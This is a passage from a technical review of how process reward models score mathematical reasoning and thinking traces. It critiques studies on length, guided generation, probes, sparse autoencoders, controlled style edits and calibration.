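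Low scores on DeltaBench don't by themselves show that thinking traces are too unfamiliar to reward models. He and colleagues also prompted language models to look for errors, and the best of them, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8. GPT-4o got 30.9 and DeepSeek-R1 28.4. R1 writes thinking traces, so it should know the style, but its performance was 36% lower on its own traces than on those by other models. Finding errors in thousands of tokens of exploratory work was evidently hard for models of early 2025, whatever they had trained on. An unfamiliar subject didn't hurt the smaller Qwen PRM much either. It was built for mathematics, but its F1 was 34.2 in general reasoning and 29.6 in mathematics.

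DeltaBench provides less evidence about traces that recover from a mistake, because He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that had probably gone wrong. They found that about 68% of the reflections in the traces, where the model goes back over earlier work, were useless. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) similarly reports that training newer models to think makes them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but that these aren't the behaviours most closely associated with correct answers. So a PRM may be right to give no extra credit for "Wait, let me check".

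On DeltaBench, the PRMs' F1 stayed about the same as traces got longer, while the prompted language models' F1 fell, which looks reassuring for the PRMs.

### Verdicts on long traces in 14 fields

Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they tested verdicts on whole solutions. They trained an ORM, a PRM and two generative verifiers from the same base model. Of the two generative verifiers, the outcome verifier gives one verdict on the whole solution, and the stepwise verifier judges each step and stops at the first wrong one. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 training solutions for each.

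In mathematics, where the team trained on the human labels in PRM800K, the PRM beat the ORM in best-of-N, and both generative verifiers beat both conventional models. Across the 14 fields, the ORM did as well as the PRM, the stepwise verifier did worse, and the outcome verifier did best. This order also held with two other base models, and on average over solutions by five language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Few comparisons in this literature are as well controlled. With ten sampled checks, however, the outcome verifier took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as the PRM or the ORM.

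Lee and colleagues sorted the solutions by length into eight groups, from 1–2 steps to 14–162. The PRM and the stepwise verifier lost much more accuracy on the longer solutions than the ORM and the outcome verifier did. The team also correlated the average number of steps in each field with the gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the stepwise verifier, −0.06 for the PRM, 0.32 for the ORM and 0.40 for the outcome verifier. With 14 fields, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant, so this comparison shows a problem with length only for the stepwise verifier.

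The two length results are compatible. On DeltaBench a PRM judges each section, and its error rate per section can stay constant as traces get longer. When it judges a whole trace, a longer trace gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

However, Lee also found that the minimum, mean, product and last-step rules performed about equally, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. If isolated false alarms were the main problem, the last-step rule should have avoided most of them. Scores that stay low after one bad step would explain why the choice of rule made little difference, and the first-error convention would tend to produce such scores. Alternatively, most of the solutions may have been too uniform for the choice to matter.

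The PRM may have lost its advantage only because its labels had more mistakes. Going from mathematics to the 14 fields changed the subject and length of the solutions, but it also replaced human step labels with labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The ORM's labels didn't get worse, since a script can compare multiple-choice answers exactly. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of label mistakes by randomly flipping some of the labels in PRM800K, and found that the PRM was very sensitive to them. Real labelling mistakes aren't random, though. A judging model probably makes more of them on long and difficult solutions, so their effect would look just like an effect of length.

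The stepwise verifier was more robust to flipped labels, so its failure needs another explanation. Lee and colleagues found a plausible one in how they built its training set. They had QwQ-32B write example checks and kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels. For the stepwise verifier, the verdicts had to match on every step up to the first error, and long solutions often failed this filter. This left 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome verifier, and the stepwise examples were considerably shorter than the test solutions. Gains were also smaller in fields with a larger length mismatch (a correlation of −0.63).

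If this is right, the stepwise verifier did badly on long solutions partly because its training data contained few of them. That would be a style shift in length, which is a separate problem from stepwise scoring itself. The team tried to fix the mismatch with new labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a looser filter. More long solutions passed the filter, but the mismatch hardly shrank and the results didn't improve. Because the mismatch remained, this attempt is little evidence for or against the explanation. It is some evidence that bad labels weren't the stepwise verifier's main problem.

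Lee and colleagues first blamed stepwise scoring in general. In the revised version of their paper, they blame only the stepwise verifier, which is closer to what the data support.

The ORMs might do well only because they remember the answers. To test this, Lee and colleagues took the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the correct answer, and replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs did much worse, and the 7-billion-parameter ones lost more than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, so the ORMs do use the reasoning.

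Most of the solutions in this study, including those with dozens of steps, came from ordinary chat models, so the study is good evidence about length but weak evidence about thinking traces.

### Guiding a model while it thinks

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used a PRM to guide seven models, three of which write thinking traces. At each step, the model wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored them, and the highest-scoring one was added to the solution. The table gives accuracy without and with guidance.

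| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH (500) | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (thinking) | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
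| gpt-oss-20b (thinking) | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |

Guidance raised the four standard models' accuracy on every benchmark, by 6.9 points on average. Some relative gains were 70% or more, mostly because the starting scores were low. The thinking models' accuracy fell in eight of nine cases, by 2.2 points on average. The largest relative fall in the table is about 12%, for Qwen3-8B on MinervaMath, but Dontsov and colleagues report losses of up to 14%.

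The ninth case contradicts the paper's conclusion that guidance doesn't help thinking models. With guidance, R1-Distill-Llama went from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in points in the whole study. The 41.5% may be a mistake in the table, because without guidance the model solved only 32% of these problems at least once in four attempts, and no other guided result is higher than the corresponding unguided four-attempt figure. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

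The thinking models' unguided scores are also suspiciously low. They solved between 54% and 74% of the 500 MATH problems, while models of this kind usually solve around 90% when they have enough room to think. The cause could be a length limit or a problem with extracting the answers, and either might affect guided and unguided runs differently.

Most of the individual losses are small. On MATH they are 6, 10 and 23 problems out of 500, and two runs can easily differ by three percentage points by chance. Still, eight losses in nine cases would be surprising if guidance had no effect. The study is fairly good evidence that this PRM didn't help these models the way it helped the others, and weaker evidence that it harmed them.

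Dontsov and colleagues attribute the failure to the style of the traces. They note that guidance helped DeepSeekMath, which was trained with reinforcement learning but doesn't write thinking traces, so the thinking probably matters more than the training method. But thinking traces also differ from ordinary solutions in ways that would make guidance less useful even if the PRM scored both styles equally accurately.

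One reason is that the thinking models had less to gain. With four attempts instead of one, the share of problems solved rose by 12 points for the standard models but only 6.6 for the thinking models, and by a single point for Qwen3-8B on MATH. The choice of each step also matters less when a model corrects its own mistakes. Five candidate steps from a standard model might lead to a right answer with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.6. If a thinking model would catch most mistakes later, its candidates might range only from 0.70 to 0.74, so even choosing the best one would help very little.

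The steps may also have been the wrong size. A paragraph in a thinking trace can be a complete sub-task or a single remark about trying another method. Five versions of such a remark may differ only in wording, so the PRM's choice between them depends on noise or a preference for certain wording, and this can happen many times in one trace. He and colleagues grouped paragraphs into sections for a similar reason. Nobody seems to have repeated the guidance experiment with sections as steps, which would be a simple test of how much splitting at blank lines matters.

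The paper's sample solutions show that tidiness can be a poor guide to correctness. The problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The NuminaMath solution pairs the terms in a neat numbered list and gets −50, but then adds 100 without justification and answers 50. The R1-Distill-Llama solution gets −50, proposes a general formula, finds that it fails for n = 2, replaces it and ends with −50. A PRM that followed the first-error convention would reject both solutions.

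Lower scores for thinking traces in general would also not explain the bad choices. All five candidates came from the same model and continued the same trace, so they mostly shared a style, and a general penalty would leave their order unchanged. Style could have caused the bad choices only if the candidates differed in style, for instance because some expressed hesitation and others contained calculations. Otherwise, the PRM must have become worse at distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Dontsov and colleagues looked inside the PRM to find out what was happening.

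### What linear probes can read

A neural network processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. A linear probe tests what someone could read from these numbers with a very simple formula. For a step with activations $h$ at some layer, the probe predicts the PRM's final score $r$ as

$$\hat r = w\cdot h + a$$

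where researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $a$ on one set of steps and test them on another. They measure success with

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (r-\hat r)^2}{\sum (r-\bar r)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

Dontsov and colleagues fitted a probe at each of the PRM's 28 layers, using 12,000 steps from each model. For the standard models, $R^2$ started near zero and rose only in the later layers, but for the thinking models it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Early layers mostly represent individual words and their immediate context, so the team concluded that the PRM scores thinking traces by shallow pattern matching.

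The difference between the two groups is striking, but it could arise even if the PRM treated all text in the same way. Suppose that every score is the sum of a surface part, which a probe can read at layer 2, and a deeper part, which it can't. Then

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{surface part})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{surface part})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{deeper part})}$$

if the two parts are independent. Let the deeper part have a standard deviation of 0.24 in both groups. The paragraphs of a thinking trace vary a lot on the surface, from one-line remarks to pages of algebra, so let the surface part have a standard deviation of 0.30 there. In a standard solution, where the steps look much alike, let it be 0.03. The probe's $R^2$ is then 0.61 for the thinking traces and 0.02 for the standard solutions. In this example the PRM applies one rule to both, and its judgement of the mathematics is equally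 good in both.

The team's train-test split could also have raised the scores. They describe splitting the steps 5:1 but don't mention keeping all the steps from a trace in the same set. If a thinking trace has 100 steps, 12,000 steps come from only 120 traces, and nearly every test step has dozens of steps from the same trace in the training set. A probe could then do well by associating features of the problem with whether the PRM scored that trace high or low. With 8 steps per solution, the 12,000 steps come from 1,500 solutions, which makes this much harder. Splitting the data by problem would rule out this explanation.

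A successful probe shows only that the information is present at that layer, and later layers may not use it. The probe here was trained to predict the PRM's own score, so it can't show whether that score was right.

### Features that respond to formatting

Probes don't reveal what the early signal consists of. To find out, Dontsov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that people can try to interpret. This helps because a single number in the activations usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and rewrites the activations $x$ of each token as a sum of only a few of them:

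$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and the sum while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is strongest and try to name what it responds to. One feature in this PRM responds to terms such as "remainder", "slope" and "perimeter".

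The team trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, about 60 of them active at a time, on 800 million tokens of text by Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1. They then analysed layer 15, just past the middle, where the autoencoder captured 73% of the variation in the activations. For each feature they calculated

$$\text{preference}=\frac{\bar f_{\text{thinking}}}{\bar f_{\text{thinking}}+\bar f_{\text{standard}}}$$

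from its average strength per token in the two kinds of text. A feature that is equally strong in both scores 0.5. The team kept features above 0.7, which are at least 2.3 times as strong in thinking traces. They required this to hold across many pairings of models and benchmarks, and tested it again on pairings they had set aside. Fifty features passed. By the team's reading, 10 of these respond to mathematical expressions, terms or phrasing, and 40 respond to white space, punctuation, special characters and other matters of presentation.

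The number 40 depends on how one sorts the features. Some of the example presentation features respond to mathematical symbols, Greek letters and special operators, which can be part of the mathematics as well as its layout. Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting features is subjective. The statistical tests are also less strict than they appear. The 108 pairings reuse the same three thinking models and four standard ones, so the pairings the team set aside weren't really new.

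The paper reports that 99% of all the features had a preference below 0.1, and describes these as barely distinguishing the two kinds of text. Under its formula, however, a score below 0.1 means that a feature is either at least nine times as strong in standard solutions or almost never active. The second seems more likely, and it would mean that the 50 features come from a rather small set of active ones.

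### Whether these features move the score

Dontsov and colleagues selected the 50 features for being active in thinking traces, without using the PRM's score, yet they describe them as direct evidence that the PRM relies on style instead of mathematics. Thinking traces have unusual formatting, so features that distinguish them from other text will often be formatting features. Similar features would probably turn up in an ordinary language model, since any model that reads text has to represent line breaks and punctuation. The 80% figure describes how the two kinds of text differ, not how much of the PRM's score comes from presentation.

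*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, shows what the missing quantity looks like. If a reward model computes its score from the final layer as $w_r\cdot x$ plus a constant, then feature $i$ contributes

$$f_i\,(w_r\cdot d_i)$$

to the score. A formatting feature with strength 10 and an alignment $w_r\cdot d_i$ of 0.001 adds only 0.01. A feature with strength 0.5 and an alignment of 0.4 adds 0.2. Choosing features by how active they are would find the one that hardly matters and could miss the other. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point for language models in general, that a feature can be strongly associated with a behaviour and have little effect on it.

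Choosing features by the reward instead could select ones that indicate a complete solution rather than good reasoning, as the title of *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) suggests. The paper compares 1,000 high-reward traces with 1,000 low-reward ones, and the high-reward traces are also longer.

At layer 15 the simple formula doesn't apply, because 12 more layers transform the activations before the PRM produces a score. Researchers have to use ablation, which means replacing $x$ with $x-f_i d_i$, running the rest of the model, and seeing how the score changes. Dontsov and colleagues report no ablation in the main text or appendices. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a similar intervention for reward models. It generates pairs of responses that differ in format, uses them to find format-related features, and suppresses those features during scoring.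 These pairs are a better starting point for the purpose because they are meant to differ in little besides presentation.

For guided generation, a change in scores wouldn't be enough to support the explanation from style. Removing the 40 features might raise the scores of all five candidates equally, which would confirm that the PRM penalizes the format but leave every choice unchanged. If the explanation is right, removing them should change which candidate wins, and the thinking models should then solve more problems. Removing 40 equally active features at random would be a sensible control. Dontsov and colleagues tested only one PRM, and none of the 2026 autoencoder papers mentioned here repeats their experiment, but the group has released its autoencoders, so other researchers could run the ablation without training new ones.

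## Controlled edits: same mathematics, different presentation

Researchers can also test for an effect of style without looking inside the reward model. They take a trace, change its presentation but not its reasoning, and have the reward model score both versions. Any difference between the scores should then come from style. Comparisons of different writers can confuse style with accuracy, but this design mostly avoids that problem because both versions answer the same question and reach the same result.

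In the numbered solution to the algebra problem, for example, someone could insert "So far, the denominator is 3x − 7" after step 1 or start step 3 with "Clearly" without changing the argument. Swapping steps 3 and 4 would change the argument, because step 4 expands an equation that step 3 introduces.

Language models often do the editing, and they tend to change more than the instructions ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos, whatever else it was rewriting. Suppose a model that adds words to a solution also tidies the notation. If the extra words lower the score by 0.05 and the tidier notation raises it by 0.05, the score stays the same and the extra words seem to have no effect. *RATE* has the model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original style, then compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have the tidy notation,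 so the difference is −0.05, the effect of the extra words alone. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the intended edit.

### Restatements, reordered steps and confidence words

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 traces. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions for each of 1,000 problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench (a test set for PRMs). In half of the solutions, the same model inserted a mistake near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. People read 200 of these corrupted traces and found that 98% kept the original style, so a PRM couldn't easily detect them by their format.

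The team made three edits:

- Restatements. New steps repeat what the solution has established, with openings such as "To summarise the progress so far".
- Reordering. A program tracks which steps define and use each variable, and moves only steps that don't depend on each other. It either reverses their order or moves the one that the PRM scored highest to the front or the back.
- Confidence words. Every step begins with a phrase such as "Clearly", "By definition" or "Without loss of generality".

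Three annotators checked 500 edited traces. They judged the reasoning intact in 96.4% of those with restatements, 88.7% of the reordered ones and 98.9% of those with confidence words. The team removed the failures the annotators found, but most traces were never checked by a person. If the same rates hold for the unchecked traces, about one in nine of the reordered ones has its steps in an order that doesn't work.

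Shihab and colleagues use two main measures. Let $S$ be a trace's score before the edit, $S'$ its score afterwards, and $Y$ a label that is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first measure is the loss of correlation with correctness,

$$\Delta\rho = \rho(S,Y)-\rho(S',Y)$$

and the second is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10%, so that $S' > 1.1\,S$. Neither implies the other. If an edit raises all scores by the same amount, many traces gain but the correlation stays the same. If it scrambles the scores, the correlation falls even when the average doesn't move.

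Each trace's score in this study is the mean of its step scores. The last row of the table gives results for a control, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the team prompted to judge whole solutions.

| Model | Correlation before | Loss: restatements | Loss: reordering | Loss: confidence words | Traces gaining over 10%, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4%, 32.8%, 6.5% |
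| Qwen, 7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6%, 21.5%, 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8%, 30.2%, 9.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8%, 15.1%, 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9%, 1.4%, 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | not given |

Reordering lowered the correlation most for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, and restatements lowered it most for Qwen and DeepSeek. Confidence words had little effect on any of them. Random neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, about as much as confidence words did. RLHFlow's correlation was already so low that it had little room to fall.

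Faulty reorderings could account for some of these losses. If a PRM scored every correct trace with a faulty reordering as if it were a wrong trace, the score gap between correct and wrong traces would shrink by 11.3%, and the correlation would fall by about the same proportion. The correlation would drop by 0.05 for Qwen and 0.04 for DeepSeek, which is close to their entire losses. This would explain less than a third of Math-Shepherd's loss and less than half of Skywork's. So there is good evidence that two of the five PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Skywork, are sensitive to the order of independent steps, and little evidence for the other three.

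The 47.6% for Qwen also needs careful interpretation. Scores stop at 1, so a trace that already scores above 0.91 can't gain 10%. The measure therefore mostly counts traces with low scores, and nearly all of these could come from the corrupted half.

### Why restatements raise an average

*EST-PRM* includes a theorem about restatements. If a trace has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone inserts $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\mathrm{ins}}$, the new mean is

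$$\frac{k\bar r+m\bar r_{\mathrm{ins}}}{k+m}$$

and subtracting $\bar r$ gives the change,

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\mathrm{ins}}-\bar r\right)$$

Adding restatements raises the mean step score exactly when they score higher, on average, than the original steps. If eight steps average 0.70 and four restatements score 0.90 each, the mean becomes (5.6 + 3.6)/12 = 0.767, a gain of 9.5%, which falls below the 10% threshold. With the same restatements, a trace that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.70 and passes the threshold, while one that starts at 0.90 stays at 0.90. For Math-Shepherd, restatements lowered the average score by 0.027, so they probably scored worse than the original steps.

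The formula also implies that restatements matter more in short traces. Qwen's correlation fell by 0.108 on GSM8K, where solutions are short, compared with 0.089 overall.

But this inflation doesn't by itself change which traces score highest. If every trace has eight steps and gains four restatements at 0.90, each new score is two thirds of the old one plus 0.30, so the order and the correlation stay the same. Qwen's loss must come from something else, such as differences in length between traces or restatements that score better in some traces than in others. The restatements may also change the scores of later steps, because a PRM reads all the earlier text before it scores a step. The theorem doesn't account for this effect.

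Like any style bonus, the inflation does more harm when only some of the candidates contain restatements.

Under the minimum rule, restatements can't raise a trace's score unless they change the scores of other steps, because the weakest step is still there. Under the product rule, four restatements scoring 0.90 each would cut the trace's score by about a third. Shihab and colleagues tested only the mean, so the 47.6% figure is a poor guide to how the Qwen PRM behaves with the minimum rule, which suits its training better.

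Padding inside the steps, by contrast, can probably inflate scores even under the minimum rule, because it can raise the weakest step's score too. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened each step, either by repeating its text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it, without changing the number of steps. Longer steps scored higher, although a manual check of 300 rewritten passages found that 95.3% kept their meaning. PRMs then used the minimum rule to choose from eight original solutions and eight padded copies. On MATH, the Qwen PRM's choices averaged 595 tokens. With a correction that includes a length penalty, they averaged 331 tokens, and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. The penalty was bound to make the choices shorter, but the gain in accuracy suggests that the PRM had been choosing some wrong solutions over correct ones because of their length.

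Other graders may penalise extra checks. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of steps in PRM800K with the human labels. The model accepted steps 7.8 percentage points less often than people did, and verification steps 11.9 points less often. The comparison involved no edits, so the verification steps may differ from the others in ways besides their purpose.

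### Why reordering weakens the correlation

The second theorem in *EST-PRM* covers edits that add noise. Let $S'=S+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ averages zero and has nothing to do with either the original score or correctness. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, while the variance of the score grows from $\sigma_S^2$ to $\sigma_S^2+\sigma_\eta^2$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. If the noise has $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the original scores, the new correlation is therefore

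$$\frac{\rho(S,Y)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the divisor is $\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.12$, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.36.

Math-Shepherd's fall from 0.381 to 0.229 is much larger. Noise would need a standard deviation 1.3 times that of the original scores to produce it. The team's plot doesn't look like pure noise either, because reordering raised the scores of the corrupted traces and left those of the correct ones roughly unchanged, so the change depended on correctness. The average score rose by 0.021, so the corrupted half gained about 0.04 if the correct half stayed the same. Shihab and colleagues say that the plot matches the theorem, but it contradicts one of the theorem's assumptions.

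A possible explanation is that reordering moves the mistake. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each step before a mistake and 0.2 to the mistake and everything after it. In an eight-step trace with the mistake in step 4, the mean is 0.46. Moving two later steps that don't depend on the mistake ahead of it raises the mean to 0.64. Moving steps from before the mistake to after it would lower the mean. A correct trace has no mistake to move, so its score would stay about the same.

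On this account, the change comes from averaging scores that stay low after an error, rather than from any bias in the PRM toward one order. Math-Shepherd and Skywork both estimate the chance of eventual success, which should stay low after an uncorrected mistake. Scoring the same traces with the last-step rule would test this explanation, since the order of earlier steps should then matter much less.

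### Rewording hardly moves the score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found far less sensitivity to style. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, applies eight edits to solutions from ProcessBench. Four should leave the score unchanged, and the other four break the reasoning or its connection to the question. GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked that they made the intended changes. The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets. Scores use the minimum rule for Qwen and the last-step rule for Skywork.

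| Edit | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| New order within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
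| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The first four edits changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Shortening the wording of each step lowered scores very little, which is encouraging for terse solutions that keep every step. But people who write tersely often leave out whole steps, which this edit did not test.

The checking procedure may make the PRMs look steadier than they are. The team manually reviewed only the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5, and removed those with faulty edits. Faulty edits that changed the score less would have stayed in, so the filter could only reduce the spread of score changes. The team also compared each original directly with its rewrite, so the opposing side effects that *RATE* warns about could have cancelled out.

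Reward models that score whole replies are less steady. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on GSM8K. The team had a language model expand correct solutions from 171 words to 477 on average, and compared both versions with a wrong solution of 184 words. An older reward model did better when the correct solution was long. Several newer ones did worse, which the team attributes to training data designed to remove a preference for length.

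When Fein and colleagues put the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average over four sets of questions. Confidence words in *EST-PRM* had almost no effect, but the two tests differ in more than the words. The hedged answers were only a sentence long, so the hedge made up much of the text. It also appeared only in the correct answer, so a general penalty for hedging would change which answer scored higher. *EST-PRM* edited correct and wrong traces alike, so an equal bonus for confidence would leave its correlation unchanged.

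### Wrong questions and missing steps

The other four edits in PRM-BiasBench test whether PRMs detect real flaws. In the table, Qwen's scores fell sharply when the numbers in the question changed or the solution contained a false assumption, but much less when the whole question came from another problem. Skywork's fell less than Qwen's in all three cases. In the text, however, Tiwari and colleagues say that Skywork reliably penalises swapped questions, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly misses them. The table and text contradict each other on which PRM handles swapped questions better, but in both, at least one PRM often fails to detect a solution to the wrong problem.

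They conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 on average when only the numbers in the question changed. Skywork's small response to false assumptions may also be partly reasonable. In the paper's example, the solution adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and continues with the same calculation. If the assumption doesn't affect the result, the score of a PRM that predicts the final answer should change little.

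Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran similar tests earlier, with PRMs from Skywork and with an ORM and a PRM from RLHFlow. Removing the question changed the scores less than swapping it or altering its numbers, and did little harm to best-of-N selection. On average over four benchmarks, a small Llama model solved 24.8% of problems without selection and 35.2% when the ORM chose from eight solutions. When the ORM scored solutions without the question, accuracy was 32.2%, which preserved about 70% of the gain. When it was given a question from another problem, accuracy was 24.0%.

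Xu and colleagues infer that reward models check whether a solution is consistent without really understanding the question. But a solution usually repeats most of the question. Anyone who reads "5x = 2(3x − 7), so x = 14" can check the algebra without seeing the question, so removing the question takes away little information. The result for swapped questions isn't necessarily a failure either. A perfect grader would reject all eight solutions as answers to the wrong question, so its choice among them would be arbitrary.

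Their tests with missing steps are more relevant to terse writing. When the team deleted the first half of each solution, the ORM again reached 32.2%, and the PRM kept 73% of its gain. So these reward models could often pick a good solution even with its first half missing. A terse human proof differs because its author chooses which steps to leave out, and the remaining steps still form an argument.

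### How far the findings conflict

*EST-PRM* and *Reward Under Attack* mostly tested different edits, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether style matters. Where their edits are similar, as with confidence words and rewording, both found small effects. The large effects in *EST-PRM* came from adding and reordering steps, which PRM-BiasBench doesn't do. Its reordering edit only moves phrases within a step, for example by putting a conclusion before its reason. The two studies also combined step scores differently, and the mean is the rule that added steps can most easily inflate.

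Wu and colleagues found a similar divide in *reWordBench*. They trained a reward model and tested it on edited versions of the reasoning problems in RewardBench. Paraphrasing lowered its ranking accuracy by 4.9 points, while the other edits, which included typos, odd characters and layout changes, lowered it by 21.9 points on average. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

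Familiarity is a plausible explanation for the divide. When GPT-4o rewords a step, the result still looks like the model-written text that PRMs are trained on. A solution that repeatedly summarises itself or presents its steps in a strange order looks less like that text. However, none of these studies measured how unusual the edited traces were for the PRM. Fein and colleagues used a measure that could help, based on the probability one language model assigns to a reply relative to other language models. Its correlation with reward was weak, averaging about 0.1 in magnitude and reaching up to 0.4 for individual pairs of models.

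Small changes in score can also alter rankings. Suppose rewording shifts each of Skywork's scores independently, with the table's standard deviation of 0.05. Two solutions whose scores differ by 0.03 would change places about a third of the time, while two that differ by 0.30 would practically never do so. In best-of-N, the top candidates often have similar scores, so a PRM whose scores look stable on average could still choose a different solution after rewording. That would lower accuracy only if the candidates changing places had different answers.

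Shifts are also harder to see in scores near 0 or 1. If an edit lowers the log-odds of a score by 1, a score of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but a score of 0.99 falls only to 0.97. PRM-BiasBench would count the second change as negligible. A better test would rank the same set of solutions before and after the edit and report how often the top-ranked answer changes from right to wrong.

The findings on length conflict more directly. Extra words raised scores in *CoLD* and lowered them slightly in *Reward Under Attack*. The amount of padding and the choice of PRM may both matter. A small bias would also show up more clearly in *CoLD*, because a score difference of 0.01 is enough for a padded copy to be chosen over its otherwise identical original.

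### From small edits to thinking traces

Each of these edits changes one thing in an ordinary solution. A thinking trace differs from an ordinary solution in many ways at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects, so it is unsafe to extrapolate from these edits. For example, the restatement formula gives a mean of 0.88 when 92 restatements scored at 0.90 are added to eight steps scored at 0.70, but this holds only if the PRM scores the last restatement as highly as the first.

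Of these edits, the restatements in *EST-PRM* most resemble a thinking trace, since some begin with "Before continuing, I'll verify the current state", but they are still tidy summaries. None of the edits adds a new calculation to check an earlier line, an abandoned approach, or a mistake that is later corrected. Adding a mistake and its correction always changes more than the style, so an edit test can't determine what score a trace containing them deserves.

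Researchers could narrow down which features of thinking traces the PRM can't handle by turning final responses into thinking traces in stages. They could first add rechecks of correct lines, then expressions of doubt, then abandoned approaches, and score correct and wrong solutions at every stage. If the gap between their scores closed at a particular stage, the cause would be the feature added at that stage or its combination with earlier ones.

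## Calibration: how far predicted success departs from actual success

An edit test measures how much a score changes, but not whether the score was right before or after the edit. Researchers check that by comparing scores with outcomes. A reward model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the traces it scores at 0.8 are correct.

### Two measures on ten traces

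Suppose a reward model scores ten complete traces, five of which are correct.

| Score | Traces | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of success against the score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the model overestimates success.

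The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of traces $n_b$ in each group $b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar r_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the group's average score and $\bar y_b$ is its observed frequency. For the ten traces, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.20. Real scores are rarely identical, so researchers usually group them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9.

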